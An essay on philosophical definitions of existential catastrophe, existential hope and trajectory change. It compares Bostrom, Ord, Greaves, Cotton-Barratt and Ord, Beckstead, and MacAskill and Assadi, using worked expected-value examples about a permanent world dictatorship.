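# Does a broad definition of existential catastrophe erase the line between extinction risk and trajectory change?

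## What extinction, existential catastrophe and trajectory change mean

An existential catastrophe is the loss of most of what humanity's long-run future could hold, and existential risk is the chance of such a loss. Extinction is the obvious example, but the usual definitions also cover futures in which people survive and the world stays permanently bad. Because the definitions are this broad, people disagree about whether improving the long-run course of civilisation is part of reducing existential risk or a separate project.

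Work that makes a stable world dictatorship less likely might count as reducing existential risk, or as what writers about the long-term future call trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is over time. In such a dictatorship, a single government controls the whole planet, uses surveillance to catch every conspiracy, and never falls. People live under it, poor and unfree, for as long as humanity would have lasted without it.

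### Bostrom's definition and Ord's

On the most widely cited definition, the group is reducing existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept, and his *Existential Risks* (2002) counted as existential any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The paper applies the second half of that definition to a world government secure against revolt, which it lists twice, once as a regime that stops humanity from developing any further and once as a regime that develops advanced technology but realises only a sliver of the good it could do. By contrast, it classes a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as horrible but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover. Cruelty alone would not make the dictatorship existential; it counts because it is permanent and rules out so much of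 what humanity could achieve.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) adjusts the wording of the earlier definition of existential risk so that extinction must be "premature" and the potential at stake is potential for "desirable" development. It also sorts existential risks into four classes, using the idea of technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. "Humanity" in these classes means Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its species.

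| Class | What happens | Whether the dictatorship belongs here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | No, since people survive |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because it collapses for good, levels off, or keeps collapsing and recovering | Yes, if the regime blocks new technology |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that yields only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can later put right | Yes, if the regime has mature technology and uses it badly |
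| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then loses them permanently | Yes, if the regime arises only after a good start |

The dictatorship can therefore fall into three of the four classes, depending on when it arises and what it does with technology. Bostrom notes that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a judgement about value. A regime that freezes technology therefore counts as an existential catastrophe even if its subjects are content, while one that has mature technology counts only if someone judges that most of the achievable good has been lost.

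In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (the book is quoted at length in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*). He lists three kinds: extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia. The dictatorship is an unrecoverable dystopia. Ord says that very little potential remains after an existential catastrophe, but he doesn't specify exactly how much must be lost.

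A dystopia in Ord's sense need not look like one to the people living in it. His examples of a "desired dystopia" include a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion and a world that never recognises some form of injustice. He compares such cases to parents who choose not to educate their child. Nobody suffers at the time, but a catastrophic long-term result may already be unavoidable.

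### Maxipok and the size of the stakes

Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any future without existential catastrophe. The case for it rests on how much would be lost in a catastrophe. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it could support about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length in total. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (a probability of 10⁻⁸) would then save 10⁸ lives on average, a hundred times the benefit of saving a million people outright. Bostrom's higher estimates, which include space settlement and minds running on computers, make the figure vastly larger.

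The reasoning assumes that lives usually have positive value, that their value adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived. Bostrom presents Maxipok as an aid to setting priorities and says it is not absolutely valid.

An earlier paper set safety against speed. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that a one-point reduction in existential risk is worth a delay of over ten million years in settling space, since galaxies last for billions of years and one per cent of a single billion is already ten million. (The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry, suggests "astronomical stakes" for the cost of failing altogether, which leaves "astronomical waste" for the cost of delay.)

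This arithmetic does not require anyone to die early. The loss is future value that never comes about, and a permanent dictatorship could remove most of it. The 2003 paper blurs this point a little. It repeats the 2002 definition, which includes curtailed potential, but it also equates safety with the probability that humanity eventually colonises space, which a dictatorship could do. The paper can leave this case out because it assumes that the future lives in question would be worth living, which may not be true under a dictatorship.

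### Trajectories and expected value

A graph makes it easier to compare the dictatorship with extinction. Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory* (2023), puts time on the horizontal axis and the value of humanity at each moment on the vertical. The resulting curve is humanity's trajectory, and the area under it is the total value of the future:

V = ∫ v(t) dt, taken from 0 to τ, which equals v̄ × τ

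Here v(t) is the value at time t, τ is how long humanity lasts, and v̄ is the average value over that period. Using the graph requires accepting that value is roughly a quantity and that each part of it belongs to a particular time. Many theories of what is good meet these conditions. Some don't. For example, a theory that judges a history by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives is ruled out, because that average doesn't belong to any particular time.

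Extinction shortens τ, whereas the dictatorship leaves τ unchanged and lowers v̄. If the dictatorship holds average value at a twentieth of what a free world would have achieved, it removes 95% of the total value, the area under the curve. A sufficiently early extinction removes nearly all of it. The two losses are therefore similar in size, although the curves have very different shapes.

Many smaller changes also alter the curve. Ord calls a fixed rise in value at every future moment a "gain". A gain of size δv adds δv × τ, so it is worth more the longer humanity lasts. An "advancement" shifts the whole curve earlier by some period δt, for example when all progress arrives a year sooner. If humanity's end date stays the same, the benefit is roughly (v at the end − v now) × δt, because a one-year advancement in effect replaces a year at today's level with an extra year at the final level.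 This benefit does not grow with τ, even though the shift is permanent. If humanity's own technology causes the end, so that the end also comes a year earlier, the only effect is the loss of a year at today's level.

Since nobody knows which trajectory will come about, comparisons usually use expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, a free and flourishing future is worth 100 and has a probability of 80%. The dictatorship is worth 5 and extinction 0, and each has a probability of 10%. The two lines below give the expected value now and after somebody shifts one percentage point of probability from the dictatorship to the free future.

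0.80 × 100 + 0.10 × 5 + 0.10 × 0 = 80.5

0.81 × 100 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.10 × 0 = 81.45

The improvement is 0.95, compared with 1 if the point had moved from extinction instead. The gap is small because the dictatorship is nearly worthless. But if life under the regime were bad enough for that future to score −50, moving a point of probability away from it would gain 1.5, which is 50% more than moving a point away from extinction.

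### How extinction and existential catastrophe come apart

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains why extinction and existential catastrophe are not interchangeable. She begins with the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, which could happen because our descendants evolve into another species, redesign themselves, or give way to artificial minds. If these successors have the capacities that make human lives matter, and their lives go as well as ours, the end of the biological species need not be a catastrophe. Bostrom goes further and suggests that permanently ruling out any such transformation might itself be one. Ord, in passages collected by Convergence Analysis, likewise counts any new moral agents that humans give rise to as part of "humanity".

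For this reason it makes sense to reserve "extinction" for the end of both humanity and any intelligent successors. Even extinction in this sense need not be an existential catastrophe. Physical limits will presumably make survival impossible at some point, and if humanity has achieved a good part of its potential by then, Bostrom describes the ending as an existential success.

The boundary is not always clear. Suppose machines replace people and run a rich and capable civilisation, but feel nothing. Bostrom treats this as flawed realisation, since intelligent life of earthly origin continues. The best extinction-based definition Greaves can construct requires life to be sentient as well as intelligent, so under that definition the same event is an extinction. Both would normally regard it as a catastrophe and differ only over which kind.

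Conversely, humans can survive an existential catastrophe that destroys most of the future's value. Greaves lists three examples: the totalitarian takeover, a nuclear war or pandemic that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level, and climate change severe enough to permanently reduce the number of people Earth can support.

People also disagree about how bad premature extinction would be, and no definition removes that moral disagreement. Some doubt that it would be very bad, or bad at all, perhaps because they think that nobody is wronged by never being born, that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, or that other animals would be better off without us. Greaves observes that such people can still regard a technologically enforced tyranny as a disaster on the largest scale. Bostrom stipulates that every premature extinction counts as an existential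 catastrophe, even if it is fairly benign according to some theory of value. Greaves instead measures other catastrophes against the badness of extinction, and accepts that anyone who thinks extinction harmless will need a different measure.

### Three questions in one

Preventing the dictatorship therefore reduces existential risk by both Bostrom's definition and Ord's. It also changes the trajectory, as the graph shows. People who agree on both points can still disagree about whether trajectory work is "part of" existential risk reduction, because that phrase can mean several things.

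Both definitions include permanent futures of very little value, but they do not include every lasting improvement. In the numerical example, raising the value of the free future from 100 to 101 adds 0.8 to expected value without changing the probability of any catastrophe. Convergence Analysis uses the label "non-existential trajectory changes" for lasting losses too small to count as existential, and adds that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued in 2013 that lasting changes short of catastrophe deserve attention in their own right. In Ord's chapter, existential catastrophe is itself one of several things that can happen to a trajectory. Some writers therefore use "trajectory change" for all such changes, including existential catastrophes, while others use it only for the rest.

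The definitions cannot settle whether extinction risk and trajectory change call for different work. A single category can include different kinds of work, as medicine includes surgery and epidemiology. Bostrom's papers contain evidence for both answers. In his 2013 paper, he imagines a technology so destructive and so easy to make that civilisation might not survive its discovery, and suggests global coordination, surveillance and limits on hazardous information as possible protection. He notes in a footnote that coordination strong enough to monitor everyone on Earth, or to censor such information indefinitely, would bring its own risk of lasting totalitarian rule, at least without adequate safeguards. In his 2002 paper, by contrast, he lists a badly programmed superintelligence as a possible cause of both extinction and survival in a nearly worthless future, so the same safety work might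 reduce both risks.

Even if the broad definition is logically sound, the term "existential risk" can mislead. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, observed that people more often use the term for the end of our species. It quoted the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which described such a risk as a threat to "the existence of our entire species". The dictatorship would not qualify under that description. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that many of the broader cases are not obviously about the existence of anything, though she offers the reply that they concern the existence of a flourishing future. Someone new to the phrase is unlikely to read it that way without an explanation. Convergence Analysis recommends saying "extinction" when that is what one means, while the Alignment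 Forum's *Existential risk*, a reference entry for AI safety researchers, names "permanent global totalitarianism" beside extinction in its opening sentence.

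## The broad view that existential risk already includes bad trajectories

People who hold the broad view think that early extinction would be bad partly because it would kill everyone alive at the time, but mostly because it would prevent all the worthwhile life that could have followed. Anything else that removes about as much value is then bad for the same main reason, so a permanent dictatorship that removes 95% of the future's value belongs in the same category as an asteroid that removes all of it. Greaves accordingly counts as existential any event that is nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse.

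Ord reaches the same grouping by a different argument. He describes losing humanity's potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures, and his three kinds of existential catastrophe differ in what gets locked in. Extinction is then one bad trajectory among several, a curve that drops to zero and stays there. The category still excludes some terrible outcomes, such as new dark ages, which Ord sets aside in the introduction to *The Precipice* because they would not permanently destroy humanity's potential.

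Some people think the worst thing about extinction is the killing. They have less reason to group extinction with the dictatorship, which lacks that feature. Someone who holds the broad view can agree that the deaths matter enormously and still want a single term for losses on the scale of the whole future, since Bostrom's Maxipok argument is about losses on that scale.

### From extinction to expected value

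Ord and the philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out the broad view's logic in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), a four-page report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They test three definitions of existential catastrophe on two short scenarios about a totalitarian regime.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord begin by equating existential catastrophe with extinction, the end of our descendants' existence. This definition draws a natural line that everybody understands, but their first example raises a problem for it. An inescapable regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano prevents agriculture for decades and no humans survive. Under the extinction definition, the existential catastrophe is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the worst of the damage came much earlier,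 because once the regime had secured itself, it was only a matter of time before something wiped out humanity.

The story is a better test than a dystopia that lasts forever, because it contains an extinction. Someone who counts only extinctions would correctly record one catastrophe but would blame it on the volcano. If they used that record to decide what to prevent, they would study volcanoes and ignore the surveillance.

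Bostrom's definition, which adds the permanent and drastic destruction of potential, dates the catastrophe to the takeover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord then consider a version in which humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. Denying that this takeover is an existential catastrophe seems wrong, because people should try to avoid it for the same reasons that they try to avoid existential catastrophes. But if it is one and humanity later escapes, the loss of potential wasn't permanent. They conclude that potential isn't binary, since the takeover curtails it without eliminating it.

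The solution in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* is to define existential catastrophe in terms of expected value. The original definition, as readers quoted it on the forum LessWrong, was "an event which causes the loss of most expected value". The current copy replaces "most" with "a large fraction of", which may lower the threshold slightly. "Value" means whatever people care about and want in the world, so it plays the same role as "desirable" in Bostrom's definition.

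Cotton-Barratt and Ord also specify that the probabilities are objective. The LessWrong discussion shows why. Suppose astronomers discover a comet that is almost certain to hit the Earth. Everyone's estimate of the future's value collapses on the day of the announcement, so if the definition relied on people's own estimates, the announcement would be an existential catastrophe. One commenter noted that people could then keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks. One of the two authors replied that objective probabilities rule this out, and suggested imagining the estimates of an outside observer who is well informed but not perfectly informed. Another commenter still couldn't see how averaging hypothetical opinions would produce anything objective, and the author conceded that anyone who rejects objective probability altogether wouldn't want this definition.

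### A dictatorship with a small chance of escape

Greaves puts a number on the second story. In her "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a global regime is very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is a chance of around 1% that somebody overthrows it. The invented values from the earlier example show what the takeover costs. A free future is worth 100, the dictatorship is worth 5, and the expected value of the future before the takeover is 80.5. After the takeover it is:

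0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95

The takeover has removed about 93% of the expected value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe even if the 1% chance comes true.

The best possible future, however, is worth 100 both before and after the takeover. If "potential" means the value of the best future that remains possible, the takeover has destroyed none of it. Greaves rejects this reading, partly because of this case and partly because almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. Anyone who replies that such possibilities are too remote to matter has started to weigh futures by their probability, which is close to using expected value.

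Ord went back to a definition in terms of potential for *The Precipice*, but in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he counts cases "where there remains some remote chance of recovery" as destruction of potential. This wording gives the right answer when the chance of recovery is 1%, but no clear answer when it is 20%. The expected-value definition gives a figure for the 20% case (an expected value of 24, or a loss of about 70%), and people can then argue about whether that loss is large enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

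Now suppose that the regime finds the last resistance cell and the chance of escape disappears. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that humanity has now suffered two existential catastrophes, because the takeover destroyed most of the expected value and losing the chance of escape destroyed most of what remained. The second loss is that large only if life under the regime is close to worthless, since the chance of escape was slim. If the dictatorship is worth 5, losing that chance lowers expected value from 5.95 to 5, a loss of 16%. If the dictatorship is worth only 0.1, expected value falls from about 1.1 to 0.1, a loss of 91%.

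Because the definition concerns expected value, near misses can count too. When asked for a past existential catastrophe, one LessWrong commenter named the Toba supereruption and claimed that about a thousand breeding pairs of humans survived it. Others doubted that it had destroyed most of the future's value, given how things turned out. The reply was that expected value is always calculated looking forward from a particular moment. If the eruption gave humanity a probability P of dying out, it removed roughly a share P of the expected value at that time, whatever happened next. On that reasoning, a narrow enough escape was an existential catastrophe even though humanity survived. This is an odd use of "catastrophe", but the same logic makes the takeover a catastrophe even if humanity later breaks free.

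### Existential eucatastrophe and existential hope

If the prisoners of the regime escape, expected value rises sharply again. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, which they define as an event after which there is much more expected value than before. They took the word from J. R. R. Tolkien, who coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden turn for the better near the end of a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe.

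Their main example is the origin of life, which may have greatly raised the expected value of the planet's future. The rise of multicellular life and of intelligence may also qualify, to the extent that they were not inevitable. More generally, they count passing any "great filter", the economist Robin Hanson's term for a very improbable step on the way from dead matter to a lasting advanced civilisation. Expected value is far larger after such a step than before it, when the chance of passing it is still small.

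Greaves adds the industrial revolution to the historical list. For the future, she suggests the successful settlement of space, human enhancement, and "friendly" advanced AI. She says the increase in expected value should be at least comparable to the existing expected value of humanity's future, which means roughly a doubling. But she leaves open whether people today can make any plausible eucatastrophe more likely at a reasonable cost. Most of the agreed examples don't help answer this because, like the origin of life, they weren't planned.

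Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause?*, proposed two things people could work towards. The first is government that pays more attention to the long term, which might reduce existential risk once in place. The second is a shift in values that makes it normal to care about avoiding suffering. This shift might make large amounts of future suffering much less likely. Both examples therefore improve the future by reducing the chance of bad outcomes.

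This fits a criticism that Greaves makes of the 2015 report. Cotton-Barratt and Ord contrasted people who try to avert specific threats with people who steer towards a world robustly prepared for whatever comes, and described the second group as increasing existential hope. The LessWrong announcement gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group working on AI safety, as an example of reducing risk, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as an example of increasing hope. Greaves finds the link between preparation and eucatastrophe obscure. If the obstacles ahead are further dangers, preparing for them is an indirect way to reduce existential risk.

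Her criticism helps the broad view, because if work on hope is mostly indirect risk reduction, less of it remains to form a separate class. It also makes the new term less useful for choosing projects. In the LessWrong discussion, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's side offered a more modest defence, that focusing on risks may draw too much attention to direct countermeasures when aiming for a good intermediate state would work better.

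Cotton-Barratt set a high bar for what counts. A commenter on his post suggested whole brain emulation (running a human mind on a computer) and the automation of all necessary labour. Cotton-Barratt agreed that these might massively raise expected value in the medium term, but he wasn't sure they would in the long term, because humanity would probably develop both at some point anyway.

### How people have used "existential hope" since 2015

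Some readers of Cotton-Barratt's post saw a problem with the term "existential hope". One thought it sounded like the opposite of existential despair, and another would have preferred "astronomical risks" and "astronomical benefits". Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments that English has no word for the chance of a good thing. Earlier drafts had used only "existential eucatastrophe", until somebody pointed out that most people would see "catastrophe" in it and assume it meant something bad.

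The confusion with existentialism soon arose in practice. Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes advanced technology, founded the website ExistentialHope.com, which Moore (2018) reviewed. One of its pages, "Existential Angst & Existential Hope", collected key texts from the history of existentialism. Foresight later rebuilt the site, and its announcement, *Re-launching Existentialhope.com*, again contrasted existential hope with existential angst, whereas Cotton-Barratt and Ord had contrasted it with existential risk.

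Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Cotton-Barratt and Ord, wrote *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)* about a Foresight workshop he attended on turning dystopias into utopias. He first explains existential hope as they did, as the chance that things turn out much better than expected, but then treats hope as a state of mind. He says a hopeful person can see overwhelming problems and still hope that something will get us through, whereas an optimist expects good things to happen. Both meanings of hope are reasonable, but a person may become more hopeful in the second sense while the odds get worse.

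Erkers and Skoglund (2023) acknowledge that Foresight, whose existential hope programme Erkers runs, uses the term much more broadly than Cotton-Barratt and Ord seem to have intended. Foresight's website gave cryopreservation and safe fusion energy as possible eucatastrophes, without saying how much expected value an event must add. Neither would obviously qualify by the standard in Cotton-Barratt's reply about brain emulation. Quartz's *“Existential Hope” is the website the world needs* had listed "eucatastrophe" with utopia and protopia, as if it were a kind of society to aim for rather than an event.

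The philosopher SJ Beard, who worked for a decade at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), uses "existential hope" in yet another way. CSER's *Finding existential hope*, which describes a talk by Beard, explains it as the possibility that humanity can shape its own future to avoid annihilation. Hope in this sense means averting the same disasters that existential risk covers. Beard's book *Existential Hope* (reviewed by Cherry (2025) in the *Church Times*) even has a chapter called "Utopia is a Dangerous Place", according to the publisher's page.

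By 2026 Foresight was defining existential hope as the belief that we can build a future in which humanity "doesn't just survive, but flourishes". The definition appears in *What if the future could actually be good?*, the introduction to the newsletter of its Existential Hope programme. The newsletter's May and June 2026 issues covered ageing, political polarisation and AI. The programme also runs a podcast and, according to Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope*, supports seven fellows a year. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on the risks and benefits of powerful technology, published a recommended grant of $485,000 to expand the programme. The money is for "compelling, actionable visions" to guide beneficial technology.

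On Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, a humanity that survives forever but never flourishes has suffered an existential catastrophe. Existential risk reduction is therefore partly about flourishing, though the contrast between surviving and flourishing suggests otherwise. Ord himself was on the programme for *Existential Hope Day*, a Foresight event on how to reach a really good outcome "rather than just survival".

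### When losing a possible gain is a catastrophe

Greaves uses a simple model to show how existential hope and existential risk are closely connected under the 2015 definitions. Take some proposition S, such as that humanity develops advanced AI that reliably shares its goals. Suppose that the future is worth far more if S is true than if it is false, and that even the future without S is far better than extinction. If S is neither very likely nor very unlikely, expected value would rise a lot if S came true and fall a lot if S turned out false. Anyone who makes S more probable therefore reduces existential risk and increases existential hope at the same time.

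The next table uses invented values: 100 for S, 10 for the future without it, and 0 for extinction. The future has only the first two as possible outcomes.

| Chance of S | Expected value now | Loss if S becomes impossible | Gain if S becomes certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10.9 | 8% | 817% |
| 50% | 55 | 82% | 82% |
| 99% | 99.1 | 90% | 1% |

If S has a 50% chance of happening, preventing this eucatastrophe is itself an existential catastrophe. Humanity loses nothing it already had, but the loss is measured against expected value, most of which came from the chance of S. At 99%, ruling S out is an even bigger loss, while securing it hardly changes anything because, as Greaves says, S is then close to being the status quo. At 1%, the arrival of S would be a eucatastrophe, but losing the chance of it would reduce expected value by only 8%.

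Losing the chance of a good outcome can be a catastrophe even if the outcome was unlikely, provided it is good enough. If S is worth 10,000 and the alternative is worth 10, a 1% chance of S brings the expected value to 109.9. Ruling S out lowers it to 10, a loss of 91%. A LessWrong commenter raised this kind of case as an objection, doubting that losing a small chance of something enormous should count as a catastrophe. The reply was that Bostrom seems to have this kind of case in mind. Humanity may have only a small chance of settling the galaxy, but that chance may account for much of the expected value, so an event that eliminates it counts as a catastrophe even if billions of people go on to live good lives.

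That answer is consistent with the broad view. It also stretches the word "catastrophe" well beyond its ordinary meaning, since in this example nobody's life gets worse and the world may look much the same the next day.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord noticed the same symmetry in Bostrom's definition. They say that failing to achieve a eucatastrophe already counts as a catastrophe under this definition, because it compares the future with the best that humanity could reach. They still distinguish the two terms because people think more naturally about events than about non-events. If life could have arisen on a planet but never does, it is clearer to talk of a missed eucatastrophe than of a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

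Greaves applies this to space. The first self-sufficient settlement beyond Earth is an event, and might be a eucatastrophe. Never settling space isn't an event, so by this convention it isn't a catastrophe. Something that makes settlement much less likely, such as a permanent and well-enforced ban, could be a catastrophe. The distinction affects what people call a loss more than how large it is. If governments let an opportunity fade over two centuries without deciding against it, no single event marks the loss, but as much expected value may disappear as under a ban.

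People who hold the broad view can account for large improvements as well as large losses by pairing existential risk with existential hope. Existential risk covers bad trajectories and the loss of gains that were already expected. A campaign that prevents cruel values from becoming permanent therefore reduces existential risk, if those values would destroy most of the future's worth. The broad view needs existential hope to cover big improvements that nobody had counted on. A campaign that gives humanity an unexpected chance of a far better civilisation adds to existential hope. In the 1% row of the table, somebody working towards S does not noticeably reduce existential risk, because everyone already expected the world without S.

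### Changes too small for either word

Many lasting changes are neither catastrophes nor eucatastrophes. The small improvement to the free future in the earlier example raises expected value by only about 1%. The EA Forum's reference entry *Trajectory change* gives a harmful example from Beckstead, the permanent loss of a dolphin species that people really loved. He calls this a much smaller trajectory change than an existential catastrophe. The loss might last as long as humanity does without eliminating anywhere near most expected value.

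Small improvements can also add up. Ord's account of trajectories includes "enhancements", each of which makes every moment of the future better by a fixed proportion, such as 1%. Seventy successive 1% enhancements would roughly double the value of the future (1.01^70 ≈ 2). Together they would be as large as a eucatastrophe, though none would qualify alone. Calling the whole series a single event would make almost any long period of progress an "event", so the word would exclude little.

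Cotton-Barratt points to another difference between his concept and Beckstead's, which he considers similar. He says it is extremely hard to tell when a trajectory change has occurred, because nobody knows what the long-term future will look like, but people can have a much better idea of how their expectations have changed. Suppose a treaty lowers the chance of a war that would never have broken out anyway. The treaty raised expected value when the parties signed it, but it may not have improved the actual course of history. Someone who wants to increase existential hope can count the treaty as a success straight away, while someone looking for an actual change of trajectory may never find out whether the treaty caused one.

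### Whose values decide

The most common objection in the LessWrong discussion was that the expected-value definition depends on who is doing the valuing, whereas whether a species is extinct does not. One commenter complained that the new definition rests entirely on the word "value", which is open to wildly different interpretations. He suggested that irrefutable proof that the story of Jesus was a hoax would count as an existential catastrophe for a devout Christian. Others added that believers in the Rapture might welcome a new world war, and that a world in which everyone held values dramatically different from one's own might be a catastrophe even if nobody died.

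One author accepted much of this. He replied that what counts as an existential catastrophe does depend on one's moral framework, and that this seems appropriate. He denied that the definition requires any particular framework, such as utilitarianism, but granted that the extinction definition avoids the problem and that this is a point in its favour. He and his co-author had made the probabilities objective and deliberately left the values subjective.

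Bostrom's definition also depends on values, because it needs a judgement about which development is "desirable". Even extinction is less clear-cut than it looks. In the same discussion, one commenter would not call it extinction if everyone uploaded their minds to computers, while another thought that Christians would see forced uploading as a form of death. A neutral definition doesn't avoid values either, because people still have to decide whether to spend money preventing what falls under it. Greaves says the choice of definition changes what people disagree about. With a neutral definition, they agree on which events are existential catastrophes and argue over how bad they are, whereas if badness is part of the definition, they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible and argue over which events qualify. She doesn't think either is clearly better for discussion.

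In a post from early 2015, Sandberg pointed out that the expected-value definition breaks down under some theories of value. If the future's value has no upper limit, and extremely high values are not improbable enough, its expected value can be infinite or undefined, and losing "most" of it then has no clear meaning. He suggested comparing whole probability distributions instead. An event makes things worse if it lowers the chance of reaching some levels of value without raising the chance of reaching any other, even where no average exists. This test doesn't show how much worse things got, so it can't tell a catastrophe from a small setback. Sandberg added that people may discover that something they thought worthless was hugely important, and would then have to change their list of catastrophes.

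The broad definition causes practical trouble when people quote a single figure for existential risk. Suppose two forecasters agree that humanity has a 5% chance of extinction this century and a 10% chance of coming permanently under one strict religion. The first thinks the religious world would be close to ideal, and the second thinks it would waste nearly everything worth having. The first would put existential risk at 5% and the second at 15%, although they agree about what is likely to happen. Critics of the broad definition also say that it assumes one particular vision of the future. The two forecasters could avoid that charge by giving separate figures for extinction and the religious world, and saying which outcomes they regard as catastrophes.

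## The view that lasting improvements form a separate class

On the broad view, a permanently bad trajectory is one kind of existential catastrophe. In 2013 Beckstead instead called preventing an existential catastrophe an extreme example of a trajectory change. He argued that the size of the future is a reason to care about trajectory changes in general. Later writers went further and treated lasting improvements as a class separate from existential risk reduction.

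### Beckstead's change to the argument

Beckstead accepted Bostrom's point about the stakes. He summarised the reasoning in steps, which he repeated in the Global Priorities Project's *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*. On this reasoning, maximising humanity's long-term potential matters most because the expected value of the future is astronomically large. Some actions would reduce existential risk by an amount that isn't ridiculously small. Therefore, which actions are best depends primarily on how they affect existential risk.

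The last step follows only if nothing else people can do for the long-term future is as effective as reducing existential risk. Beckstead saw no reason to assume that. He replaced "reduce existential risk" with "change our development trajectory" in the last steps, and concluded that the best thing to do depends primarily on how our actions affect that trajectory. This claim is safer than Bostrom's, because preventing an existential catastrophe also changes the trajectory, but Beckstead admitted that it is less focused.

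He agreed that preventing extinction would be far better than improving social norms in a way that makes the future one millionth better. But a bigger problem isn't always the better one to work on, because it may be harder to solve or already have more people working on it. Suppose one project has a one in ten million chance of preventing an extinction that would otherwise happen, while another is certain to make the whole future one millionth better. The second project is worth ten times as much.

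Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* quotes the equally general thesis of Beckstead's 2013 dissertation, that what matters most is doing what is best for the general trajectory of our descendants over millions of years and longer.

The change also makes the argument available to people who see no value in creating extra lives. In the Global Priorities Project essay, Beckstead uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a community uses up its resources, making life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. The policy also affects who has children and when, so the people who live in the worse centuries would never have existed if the community had conserved. The policy therefore leaves none of them worse off, yet conservation still seems clearly important. Beckstead adds a "Principle of Scale", on which ensuring a better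 quality of life for N people is N times as good as doing so for one. If the future contains enormous numbers of people, improving their lives then outweighs any short-term benefit, even for somebody who doesn't mind if humanity dies out.

One commenter suggested that people might accept the Principle of Scale for those alive at the same time but not for comparisons between different times. The commenter also pointed out that the principle helps make people vulnerable to "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff overrides everything else. Beckstead replied that standard versions of the astronomical waste argument have this problem too. He said he had no argument that the principle holds for very large numbers, but he saw no good reason why it should fail.

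### Survival and average value

In a common later usage, a trajectory change is a lasting improvement made by any means other than preventing an existential catastrophe. The philosopher William MacAskill drew the line differently in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In a comment on Ord's post about the trajectory graph, he wrote that the book uses "ensuring civilisational survival" for increasing τ, the length of humanity's future, and "trajectory change" for increasing v̄, its average value. Preventing a permanent dictatorship is therefore a trajectory change in the book's sense, although it also reduces existential risk in Bostrom's sense.

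MacAskill also gave a reason for keeping the two apart. Humanity will plausibly either die out within about a thousand years or last for billions, so changes to τ are close to all-or-nothing, whereas average value could fall anywhere between the worst and best possible. Considering only "drastic" changes, as definitions of existential risk do, therefore makes sense for survival but misses many of the ways average value could change.

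Ord found the two-factor model useful but didn't want to equate avoiding existential risk with increasing τ. He thought of avoiding existential risk as raising the probability that the future doesn't end now or at some intermediate point. The curve may continue after an existential catastrophe, but it usually encloses only a small area. He conceded that a vastly negative future is a problem for this simplification, because what happens after the catastrophe then matters a lot.

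### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Guive Assadi give the separation a precise form in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by dividing the value of an action into two parts. They compare the action, x, with a baseline, b, in which the person simply wastes the time or money. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. A catastrophe has a value of zero, so the expected value of each option is P × K, and the benefit of the action is:

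P_x K_x − P_b K_b

Subtracting P_x K_b and adding it back leaves the total unchanged and splits it into two terms:

(P_x − P_b) K_b + P_x (K_x − K_b)

The first term is the action's "existential impact", the benefit from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its "trajectory impact", the benefit from making the future better if no catastrophe happens. An action can have either or both.

If an action changes both P and K, part of the benefit exists only because both changed. The formula counts that part as trajectory impact, which is slightly arbitrary, since counting it under the other term would give the same total.

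Setting catastrophe to zero is a more serious simplification. It does no harm if every catastrophe is about equally bad, because all values can then be measured from that level. But suppose that catastrophes vary, and that D is the expected value of the future if one happens. The full calculation has K_b − D_b in place of K_b in the first term, and an additional term:

(1 − P_x)(D_x − D_b)

This third term is the benefit of making catastrophes less bad. In his comments on Ord's post, MacAskill gave the example of humanity losing control to an AI system with the wrong goals. A system that promotes suffering would be much worse than one that promotes something worthless. Work that shifted probability from the first outcome to the second would have neither existential nor trajectory impact under the two-term formula, but it could be extremely valuable.

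### A safer world that is worth less

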